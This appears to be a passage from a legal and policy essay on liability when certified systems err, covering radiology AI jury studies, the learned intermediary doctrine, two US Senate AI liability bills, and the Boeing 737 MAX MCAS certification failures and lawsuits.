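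The radiologist who spent eleven seconds on the chest scan is in the same position as the one whose program also missed the bleed. Based on these results, she could expect about as much blame as if she had worked without the program. She might be blamed less if the jury learned the program's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it clears that do contain the abnormality. Among participants who were told this rate, only a third sided with the patient when both the program and the radiologist had missed the bleed.

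Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic", and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This doesn't explain why disclosing error rates also helped a radiologist who agreed with the program. Perhaps a low error rate made the bleed seem hard for anyone to see.

A certificate often contains figures of this kind. The chest-scan program's certificate warned that the program would miss 8 tumours in 100, which seemed to weaken the hospital's defence, but a jury might take the figure as a sign that some misses are unavoidable. The jury's reaction could depend heavily on how the lawyers express the figure. If 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour, they could say just as accurately that the program will be wrong about roughly 1 in 1,000 of the scans it clears, which sounds much better.

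Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how people judge a missed bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the follow-up, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged the brain case. The AI always flagged the scan, and the radiologist always wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's finding. When the radiologist had also read it before seeing the finding, 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) sided with the patient, close to the figure for a radiologist without AI.

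Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, even though the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. The experiment can't show whether the extra reading or its timing made the difference, because both changed together. In the chest-scan radiologist's case, the AI missed the abnormality too, and it is unknown whether a second reading would help in that situation, as AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, points out.

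Unlike the participants in all these experiments, jurors at a trial would hear experts for each side and argue with one another before deciding. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### The pressure to agree

If jurors punish doctors for wrongly overruling an AI, doctors may stop overruling it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predict this from malpractice law in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*. They assume that a program has become demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis. Using it then becomes part of the standard of care, so a doctor who follows it meets that standard and faces less legal risk. A doctor who overrules the program takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because the program is more likely to be right. A doctor would still be negligent for following an absurd diagnosis that any competent colleague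 would have rejected.

They worry more about the long term. Hospitals would need and train fewer diagnosticians, and new programs would learn mostly from cases that older programs had diagnosed. If a program kept making the same mistake, there might be few human decisions left to reveal it.

The experiments support part of this argument. People penalised doctors for rejecting AI advice, even though participants in the chemotherapy studies were not told that the program was better than a doctor. But the penalty was clearest when the program recommended standard care, which most doctors would hesitate to abandon anyway. The 2023 results show little pressure on doctors to follow unorthodox treatment advice.

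The pressure to follow the AI looks stronger in radiology, but mostly when it flags a problem. A radiologist who dismisses a flag risks extra blame, so the safest course is to follow up every flag. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors already order additional tests and refer patients to specialists to protect themselves against lawsuits. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that the result is anxiety and unnecessary follow-up for patients and more expensive healthcare for everyone. When the AI clears a scan, jurors' attitudes leave the radiologist with about as much legal reason to look carefully as before. If she looks less carefully, complacency is a more likely cause than fear of a lawsuit.

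In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, their response to the first chemotherapy study, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) argue that a law protecting doctors who follow AI would make them more likely to rely on it even when its advice seems counterintuitive. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would make any duty to rely on an AI program depend on more than the program's average accuracy. An institution would have to endorse the program, and doctors would need enough information about it to judge whether it suited the patient. On this view, a certificate that reported only a detection rate would probably not oblige a doctor to follow the program.

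Froomkin and colleagues considered protecting doctors who disagree with an AI program. Under one proposal, a doctor who overruled the program would commit malpractice only if the decision was grossly negligent, while failing to overrule it when necessary would remain ordinary negligence. This would remove much of the fear of disagreeing, but they expected that doctors would then reject too much correct advice. They preferred to define the standard of care as the program plus "meaningful" review by a doctor, and to let courts decide case by case what that means. They admitted that this would be expensive and might put care out of some patients' reach. A hospital could meet such a standard by having a radiologist read each scan before seeing the program's answer, but if it bought the program to save radiologists' time, it would save much less.

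## The learned intermediary doctrine

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes it. The doctor, as the trained professional, then has to tell the patient what matters. American courts settled on this rule for prescription drugs decades before anyone sold medical AI. The doctrine moves responsibility towards the skilled user, whereas a certificate that excused the user would move it away.

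### How the duty passes to the doctor

A manufacturer generally has to warn users of its products about dangers it knows of or should know of. Prescription drugs are different because patients can get them only through a prescriber, who can weigh the risks for each patient. In *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia and Thomas Hamilton* (2012), Justice Green explained for the Texas Supreme Court that if the maker gave the doctor an adequate warning, the patient's failure-to-warn claim against the maker fails. A patient who never heard about the risk then has a claim only against the doctor, under malpractice and informed consent law. If the warning was inadequate or misleading, the maker remains liable if the patient shows that the bad warning led the doctor to prescribe the drug.

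The doctrine covers only warnings. A patient can still sue over a badly made or badly designed drug or device, unless another rule, such as device preemption, bars the claim.

A New York court applied the rule in 1948, but its name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), which other courts usually date to 1966. Sterling, the drug's maker, lost the case. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, an arthritis drug, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. Medical journals had described this side effect since October 1959. Sterling added it to the drug's product cards in 1960, but there was evidence that doctors rarely consulted them. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug.

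Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction so few people suffer. Some courts had accepted this argument for ordinary consumer products, since a warning is useless to buyers who don't know they are allergic. The Eighth Circuit replied that a prescription drug has a "learned intermediary", a doctor who can watch for early symptoms if the maker describes them. So the phrase first served as a reason to hold a maker liable. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The judges answered that a company was liable for negligently failing to warn "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

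An AI developer that posts a warning about a newly discovered weakness on a web page that no radiologist opens would be in much the same position as Sterling was with its cards.

### Exceptions for mass vaccination and advertising

In May 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of live polio vaccine. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which paralysed her from the waist down. The package insert warned of this danger, and the nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not pass on such warnings. No doctor was present. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge Wisdom accepted the general rule for prescription drugs, which he justified on the ground that the prescriber makes an informed judgement about each patient. But nobody had made that judgement about Anita. According to Green, the court required either a warning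 that the recipient could understand or an individual medical decision that the vaccine was right for her.

LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations* describes the case in terms of the nurse's profession, but later decisions suggest that the problem was the lack of an individual decision about Anita. The same court applied the doctrine when a child's own doctor had prescribed a vaccine and the doctor's nurse gave it. A hospital employee who only forwards an AI program's recommendations would seem to be no more of an intermediary than the clinic's nurse.

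The New Jersey Supreme Court made a broader exception in a case about Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant in a woman's arm. Its distributor, Wyeth, had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. The plaintiffs alleged that none of the advertisements mentioned side effects or the pain and scarring that removal could cause. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*, Justice O'Hern (1999) wrote for a 5–2 majority that a company that advertises a drug to patients must also warn them. He thought such advertising undermined all four premises of the doctrine: that courts should not disturb the relationship between doctor and patient, that the patient's informed consent was unnecessary, that drug makers could not reach patients, and that the subject was too complex for patients.

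Under this exception, the court would still presume that a company's warnings were adequate if they complied with FDA rules, unless the patient proved otherwise. Doctors kept their own duty to warn, and a jury could divide the damages between doctor and company.

### West Virginia's refusal and the Texas reply

Nancy Gellner died in May 1999, three days after she began taking Propulsid. Her doctor had prescribed the drug and given her free samples from its maker, Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Janssen said it had warned the doctor adequately, which the doctor denied.

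Chief Justice Davis, in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007), declined to adopt the doctrine in West Virginia. Drug companies had advertised heavily to the public since the FDA issued new guidelines in 1997, so they could reach patients directly. Doctors, meanwhile, had less time for each patient. In a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients, only a third had heard from their doctors about the dangerous side effects of their drugs. Davis added that the doctrine needed too many exceptions to be worth adopting, and that state law could already divide responsibility between a doctor and a drug company.

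Justice Maynard (2007), in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, agreed and was more worried about doctors. He wrote that under the doctrine, a small-town doctor would be solely responsible for a patient's injury while a rich manufacturer was "off the hook". He overstated this, because a doctor who considered the warning and made a reasonable choice would not be negligent. But some doctors evidently shared his concern, since the Texas Medical Association asked the court to reject the doctrine in the Texas case five years later.

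Patricia Hamilton, the patient in that case, had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. She took Remicade, made by Centocor, and said it gave her a condition resembling lupus. The package insert warned doctors about this condition, but a Centocor video that a nurse showed her did not mention it. The jury assigned 85 per cent of the fault to Centocor and 15 per cent to two of her doctors, and the trial judge entered a judgment of more than $4.6 million against the company.

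The Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Hamilton had offered no evidence that a different warning would have changed her doctors' decisions, and she saw the video only after the first infusion had begun. The court left open whether misleading advertisements might justify an exception in another case. The two doctors had already settled, one of them for $50,000, and Centocor paid nothing.

Green's opinion also answers Davis by quoting an earlier Texas decision, in which the court reasoned that patients are better off hearing about risks from their own doctor, even where the maker could reach them directly. This is a better justification than the difficulty of reaching patients, and advertising does not refute it. But it depends on doctors discussing the risks with patients, and the FDA's survey suggests that many did not. A company that has warned the doctor has little legal reason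 to check whether the doctor told the patient.

West Virginia's legislature overrode the court in 2016. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported Centocor in Texas, counted West Virginia as the 38th state to adopt the doctrine (*West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*, 2016). Under *West Virginia Code §55-7-30*, a patient who sues over an inadequate warning must prove that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to warn health care providers who were "in a position to reduce the risks of harm", and that this failure caused the injury.

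The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §55-7-23* also lets approval excuse the user. Health care providers are not liable for injuries from a drug or device if they followed the FDA-approved instructions on dosage, suitable uses and patients who should avoid it. They lose this protection if they actually knew that the product was inherently unsafe for the purpose, or if they ignored changes that the maker had publicly announced and doing so contributed to the injury. Together, the two statutes could leave a patient with no warning claim against the maker and no claim against the doctor.

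The radiologist who cleared the chest scan in eleven seconds might try to use this protection but would probably struggle. The certificate covered the program as an aid to a radiologist who reads the scan, and the patient could argue that the radiologist's own reading caused the harm. There is also some doubt whether a device with only 510(k) clearance has "approved" instructions, because the FDA insisted to Medtronic that clearance is not approval.

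### Is a clinician with an opaque model a learned intermediary?

An earlier Texas case, about a bottle cap that hit a man in the eye, set a test for when a maker can rely on an intermediary to warn users. The maker had to show that the intermediary was adequately warned and trained, knew the product and could pass a warning on. For prescription drugs, courts also expect the doctor to make an independent judgement about the patient. The doctrine is therefore justified only when the intermediary has an adequate warning, expertise and independent judgement, and a clinician who uses an AI program may lack any of them.

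A developer can warn doctors how often its program is wrong and for which patients. This helps a hospital choose a program but is less useful to a doctor looking at one result. If Cornish's doctors had known about the side effect, they could have looked for early symptoms in her eyes. A missed tumour gives no such sign, so a radiologist who knows that the program misses 8 in 100 tumours can only catch them by reading every scan herself. The developer also can't warn about failures it hasn't discovered, and its warnings may become outdated when it changes the model.

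Radiologists know how to find tumours, whatever they know about software, but generative programs that write out a diagnosis with supporting evidence are harder to check. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the doctrine assumes the clinician is better placed than the maker to verify what matters, but that when a language model produces a fluent but invented chain of evidence, the developer is better able to detect the failure in realistic working conditions. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the developer never meets the patient and a doctor with enough time can look up a citation, though it is more convincing when the doctor has only two minutes.

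Independent judgement is the hardest condition to assess. *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls the analogy with drugs strained when a clinician can't realistically reconstruct or verify what a system did, or when proper oversight depends on arrangements the clinician doesn't control. Opacity alone shouldn't be decisive, because doctors rely on trial results to prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work. It matters more whether the doctor has another way to reach or test the answer, as a radiologist does and most primary care doctors using LumineticsCore do not. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (2023), a literature review, reports that Abràmoff and colleagues would divide liability between developers and clinicians on this basis, provided that clinicians use an autonomous system properly and within its label.

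The hospital complicates this division, because it decides how long the radiologist has for each reading. The American Law Institute's Restatement covers a similar problem with drugs and devices. A maker must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health care providers won't be in a position to reduce the risk. A developer that sold its program by promising eleven-second readings would arguably have reason to know that radiologists won't be in that position. But a direct warning would not help this patient much. Someone who learns that the program misses 8 tumours in 100 can ask for a careful reading, but has no way of telling whether it happened.

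### AI behind the doctor and AI without one

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, apply the doctrine to two kinds of AI. The first supports the clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's electronic record. Because the doctor still decides, they think the doctrine may continue to protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. They note, however, that scholars doubt whether a doctor can mediate for a system whose reasoning she can't see. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, similarly expects that keeping a person in the loop may make hospitals and practitioners more likely to be liable, because the error may be connected to how that person used the tool.

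When a chatbot advises a patient directly, nobody stands between the developer and the patient, and the reason for the protection disappears. Etkin and Joralemon say that courts have consistently held that makers owe a duty directly to the patient when there is no intermediary, but they consider it unsettled which legal theory would apply to AI developers. In May 2025, a federal trial court held in Garcia v. Character Technologies that a chatbot could count as a product for design claims, despite the company's disclaimers. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeal, so the ruling is a weak precedent against the general reluctance to treat software as a product.

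Etkin and Joralemon also argue that chatbots may add to doctors' duties. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users, or roughly 7 per cent of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of it. If doctors can foresee this, a court might eventually decide that a careful doctor would ask about it. Hospital accreditation rules already require clinicians to ask what patients are taking, but they don't fully cover drugs that a patient has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice or is thinking of starting. Etkin and Joralemon recommend a short intake question about chatbot use and a written record of why the doctor accepted or rejected the chatbot's advice.

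They cite no decision that imposes this duty, so for now it is a prediction. The prediction is plausible because the question is easy to ask and bad advice about drugs can kill. Such a duty would also mean that the doctor still had some role in the lawsuit, even after being removed from the conversation.

Utah is testing an AI system that does more than give advice. Under a 2025 agreement with the state, the company Doctronic can use its AI platform to renew prescriptions for a defined list of non-controlled drugs. Etkin and Joralemon treat this pilot separately because it raises other questions about medical licensing and whether a corporation may practise medicine. They do not work out who would pay if a renewal harmed a patient.

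Under the doctrine's logic, if the platform renews a drug without a clinician's review, Doctronic can't say that it relied on a learned intermediary to catch the platform's mistake. The drug's maker is in a better position because it presumably warned whoever wrote the original prescription. But the patient may have developed kidney disease since then, and no doctor has reconsidered the warning in light of it. The patient could compare this with Anita Reyes's vaccination, where the warning existed but nobody applied it to her. The patient might also sue the original prescriber, though it would be odd to blame that doctor for a renewal they never saw. State permission to run the pilot does not by itself decide any of these claims.

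### Two Senate bills

Two bills in the U.S. Senate, the *RISE Act of 2025* and the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would give nearly opposite answers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, with a proposed start date of December 1, 2025. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The published texts are the bills as introduced, before any committee vote. Each bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time its Congress ends in early January 2027.

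The RISE Act would make AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card before release, describing the system's training data, performance and limitations, along with the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses. It must update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. If it misses an update, it loses immunity for any later harm the omission causes. The immunity does not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

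The RISE Act goes well beyond the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker that warned the doctor can still face a design claim. The Act would also displace state-law design claims against the developer, in exchange for disclosure that no agency has to check. It has no clause assigning liability to professionals, who would remain subject to ordinary malpractice law while the developer was shielded from liability. If a doctor used a well-documented program carefully and it still caused harm, the patient might recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

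The bill's definition of a learned professional might limit the immunity, because it covers only someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools such as AI. A patient could argue that a radiologist who accepted a program's answer after eleven seconds did not meet that definition, and that the developer was therefore not immune. If courts accepted this argument, developers would have a financial reason to care about how hospitals used their programs.

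Under the AI LEAD Act, developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Complying with safety regulations would count in a developer's favour without settling the case, as under the Restatement. A deployer, such as the hospital, would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. It might also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, if the developer was a party to the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request. Developers could not unreasonably limit their own liability through contracts with deployers, which might invalidate some licences like the one in Sampson.

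The hospital with the chest-scan program would therefore have a good chance of being dismissed from a lawsuit under the Act. But the patient could probably still bring an ordinary malpractice claim over the eleven seconds, because the dismissal rule applies to the new federal claims and the Act would displace state law only where the two conflict. The developer could also still make an argument much like the learned intermediary doctrine. The Act's test for a warning is what an ordinary user of the product would know, and the ordinary user of this program is a radiologist.

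## Aircraft type certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots depend on certification even more than doctors do, because a pilot can't examine an airliner's flight-control software before take-off, while a radiologist can still read a scan without the program. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a certified airliner, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing and its regulator had approved the design partly because they assumed that pilots would quickly correct a certain fault, but the crews on those two flights did not.

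### What a type certificate covers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft's design meets the safety regulations. The certificate covers only the design, including the software and the operating limits. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires it to match the approved design and be in a safe condition. The airline needs a certificate too, and to get it must show that it can maintain aircraft and train crews. Pilots need a licence and, for a large airliner, a rating for that type. Regulators in other countries make their own findings, so Indonesia's regulator validated the American certificate for the MAX and supervised Lion Air itself.

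Medicine has no full equivalent of the type rating a pilot needs to fly a 737. The FDA clears a chest-scan program and a state licenses the radiologist, but no agency tests her on that program before she uses it.

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, so it had to show compliance with newer regulations only for the parts that had changed significantly and the areas those changes affected. The FAA approved the MAX 8 in March 2017.

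Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified people outside the agency, and since 2009 Boeing has had a unit of employees authorised to make them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to apply the FAA's standards. The FAA can choose to make any finding itself, and it had a special office to oversee Boeing. Delegation is useful because the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the people who designed a system usually understand it best. The drawback is that their employer wants the approval.

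### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found in early tests that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

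Boeing also had a commercial reason to add MCAS. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that the software made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that reading was too high, the software pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

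### The three-second assumption

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the more serious classes require more analysis. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. As KNKT points out, Boeing therefore did not have to trace how individual faults could cause the failure. That analysis could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

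The classification depended on what pilots would do. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds, pull the nose back up and use the thumb switches to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow a memorised procedure that included the cutout switches.

Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator, but made the test too easy. It moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, the most that MCAS could command at high speed, not the 2.5 degrees it could command at low speed. It also didn't simulate the broken sensor. On a real flight, a falsely high reading would set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with warnings that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed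 repeated MCAS activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would fully correct each one.

So pilots were the main safeguard against a sensor failure, much as the radiologist is the safeguard against tumours the program misses. But the radiologist knows that the program exists, whereas Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and their training did not cover it.

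The Indonesian investigators concluded that the use of a single sensor "met all certification requirements", as quoted by the accident database Aviation Safety Network. They attributed this to wrong assumptions about pilots and an incomplete review of what the crew would see and hear. A design can therefore pass certification and still be dangerous if the certifier accepts a false assumption about its users.

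### Lion Air 610

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had been giving false speed and altitude warnings for several days. On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, but the replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees. A proper installation test would have revealed this. The engineer said the sensor had passed the test and supplied photographs to prove it, but KNKT found the photographs were of a different aircraft.

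On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker vibrated throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. They reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker, the use of the cutout switches or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. Indonesian rules classed the flight as a serious incident, which required an investigation. The airline's duty manager saw only a routine fault, and the safety department was closed for the night.

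The next morning, a new crew took off as Lion Air 610. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the control column in under two seconds, well within the time Boeing had assumed. But MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the thumb switches, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use them. The software activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and he countered it each time while the first officer searched for the right checklist. He then handed over the controls without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too small. He was soon pulling with 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft still descended. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

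### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. In it, the agency described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, and once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, which the captain partly corrected. The NTSB reports that after a second activation, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them, as the directive said.

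The switches stopped MCAS but did not undo its earlier adjustments, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The engines were still at take-off thrust, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and the hand wheel is hard to turn at high speed. About half a minute before impact, the electric motor briefly responded to the captain's thumb switch, so the crew had evidently turned the power back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into a field. All 157 people on board died.

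### How the blame moved

The early blame fell mostly on Lion Air and the pilots. In November 2018, DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) quoted an investigator as saying that the aircraft should not have kept flying, and reported that preliminary findings included poor safety measures at the airline. Kitroeff (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that Boeing repeatedly said pilots should have been able to handle such a malfunction easily.

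The crew that reached Jakarta is the best evidence for Boeing's view. They had the same faulty sensor and did not know about MCAS, but they found the right switches. However, MCAS activated several times before their captain worked out what was happening, and he had spoken to the engineer about the aircraft's problems before departure, which KNKT thinks may have helped. Boeing expected any trained crew to manage this failure, but only one of the three crews that faced it landed safely.

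The pilots of Lion Air 610 made mistakes. The first officer did not know a procedure he should have memorised, and his training records already noted that he had difficulty handling aircraft. KNKT also criticised the crew's teamwork. But ordinary airline pilots make mistakes like these under pressure, and a safety assessment is meant to find out whether an aircraft can survive them. The NTSB likewise noted that experts generally want designs to limit the consequences of human error.

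By October 2019 the Indonesian investigators were placing more of the responsibility on Boeing. According to The Phnom Penh Post, their chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said Lion Air's staff had done their job with the information they had, and that everything pointed back "to the manufacturer and how it [MCAS] was approved". The official report still listed nine contributing factors, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that they included missing entries in the maintenance log.

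Investigators never agreed about the second crash. The final report by Ethiopia's EAIB, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gave MCAS as the probable cause. The American and French agencies took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB said that a bird had most likely struck the sensor, and that Boeing had given information about MCAS to every airline flying the MAX four months before the crash. France's BEA listed inappropriate actions by the crew alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS. National interests may have influenced all three agencies, since the aircraft was American, its engines were partly French and the airline belonged to the Ethiopian state. The American objection has some force, because by March 2019 airlines could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. But the pilots tried the remedy in the directive, and it wasn't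 enough.

The FAA was partly to blame because of the assumptions it had accepted. The NTSB found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly. The guidance did not clearly instruct manufacturers to consider how several simultaneous alarms would affect that response. In 2002, the FAA and industry had warned in a joint study that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. In October 2019, a panel of regulators from several countries added that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

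The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, considering every alert that might accompany a fault, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It asked the FAA to warn foreign regulators, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It also asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require their installation. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who make findings on its behalf.

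### The manufacturer's liability

A type certificate protects a manufacturer much less than premarket approval protects the maker of a medical device. Both regulators examine the design in detail, but the aviation statute has no provision like the one that defeated the Riegels' lawsuit, and it expressly preserves other legal remedies. In Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive (2016), a federal appeals court held that a type certificate does not by itself bar a state-law claim of defective design.

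No jury has had to decide how much weight the MAX's certificate carries as evidence. In a 2021 agreement with the families of those killed in the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages. The trials that followed were only about the amount of compensation. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that at the latest trial, in August 2026, a victim's widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court.

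The jury at that trial awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports that another jury had awarded $49.5 million in May to the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo. The first trial, in November 2025, ended with an award of $28.45 million to a victim's widower, according to La Télé's *Crash d’un 737 MAX* (2026). These sums may not be typical, because Boeing settled nearly all the other claims on confidential terms.

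Some airlines are also suing Boeing. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that subsidiaries of Norwegian Air accuse Boeing of misleading them into buying the MAX by overstating its safety, and that in August 2026 they were seeking testimony from a former Boeing executive. The type certificate may help them show that they were right to trust the aircraft, although Boeing could answer that they relied on the FAA's judgement rather than on Boeing's statements.

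### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA, which certified the aircraft, about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for their acts and promised reforms in return for a deferred prosecution. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of the two, a former chief technical pilot, of fraud.

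In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, did not approve the deal. A year later the department signed a new agreement not to prosecute, and O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. Boeing was to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and Fortune (2025) notes that the company could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

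Some of the families tried to overturn the outcome. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court held on March 31 that the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing had broken it, that prosecutors had consulted the families sufficiently about the new one, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal. The families' lawyer complained on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case.

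*Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a $444.5 million compensation fund was about to start paying the estates of all 346 victims in September 2026. An equal division would give each estate about $1.28 million.

### Pilots, airlines and the government

The certificate did not formally protect the pilots. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how to operate it, and international rules are similar. With this authority, a captain can refuse to take off and can deviate from a rule in an emergency. It also makes the captain easy to blame, even for a fault that nobody had described to the crew. Pilots should be able to rely on the certificate for what they can't check, such as the logic of the flight software, but it is a weaker excuse for forgetting a memorised procedure.

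Airlines have fewer legal defenses. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on international air travel, an airline must compensate passengers for death or injury in an accident on board, even if it did nothing wrong. At the time of the Ethiopian crash, this strict liability covered proven losses of up to about $157,000 per passenger. Above that limit, the airline can avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. An airline that pays compensation can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The treaty generally did not apply to Lion Air 610, which was a domestic flight.

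A type certificate therefore makes no difference to the first part of a passenger's claim. For the rest of the claim, the certificate would help an airline show that buying the aircraft was reasonable, but the airline would still have to defend its maintenance and training. Ethiopian Airlines, for example, might have had to show how it responded to the FAA's directive. A similar rule for hospitals would pay the patient with the missed tumour a basic sum without argument about the eleven seconds.

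Airlines can still dispute whether an "accident" happened. Law360's *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit* reports that in October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to consider that question in the case of a 14-year-old who died of cardiac arrest on a flight.

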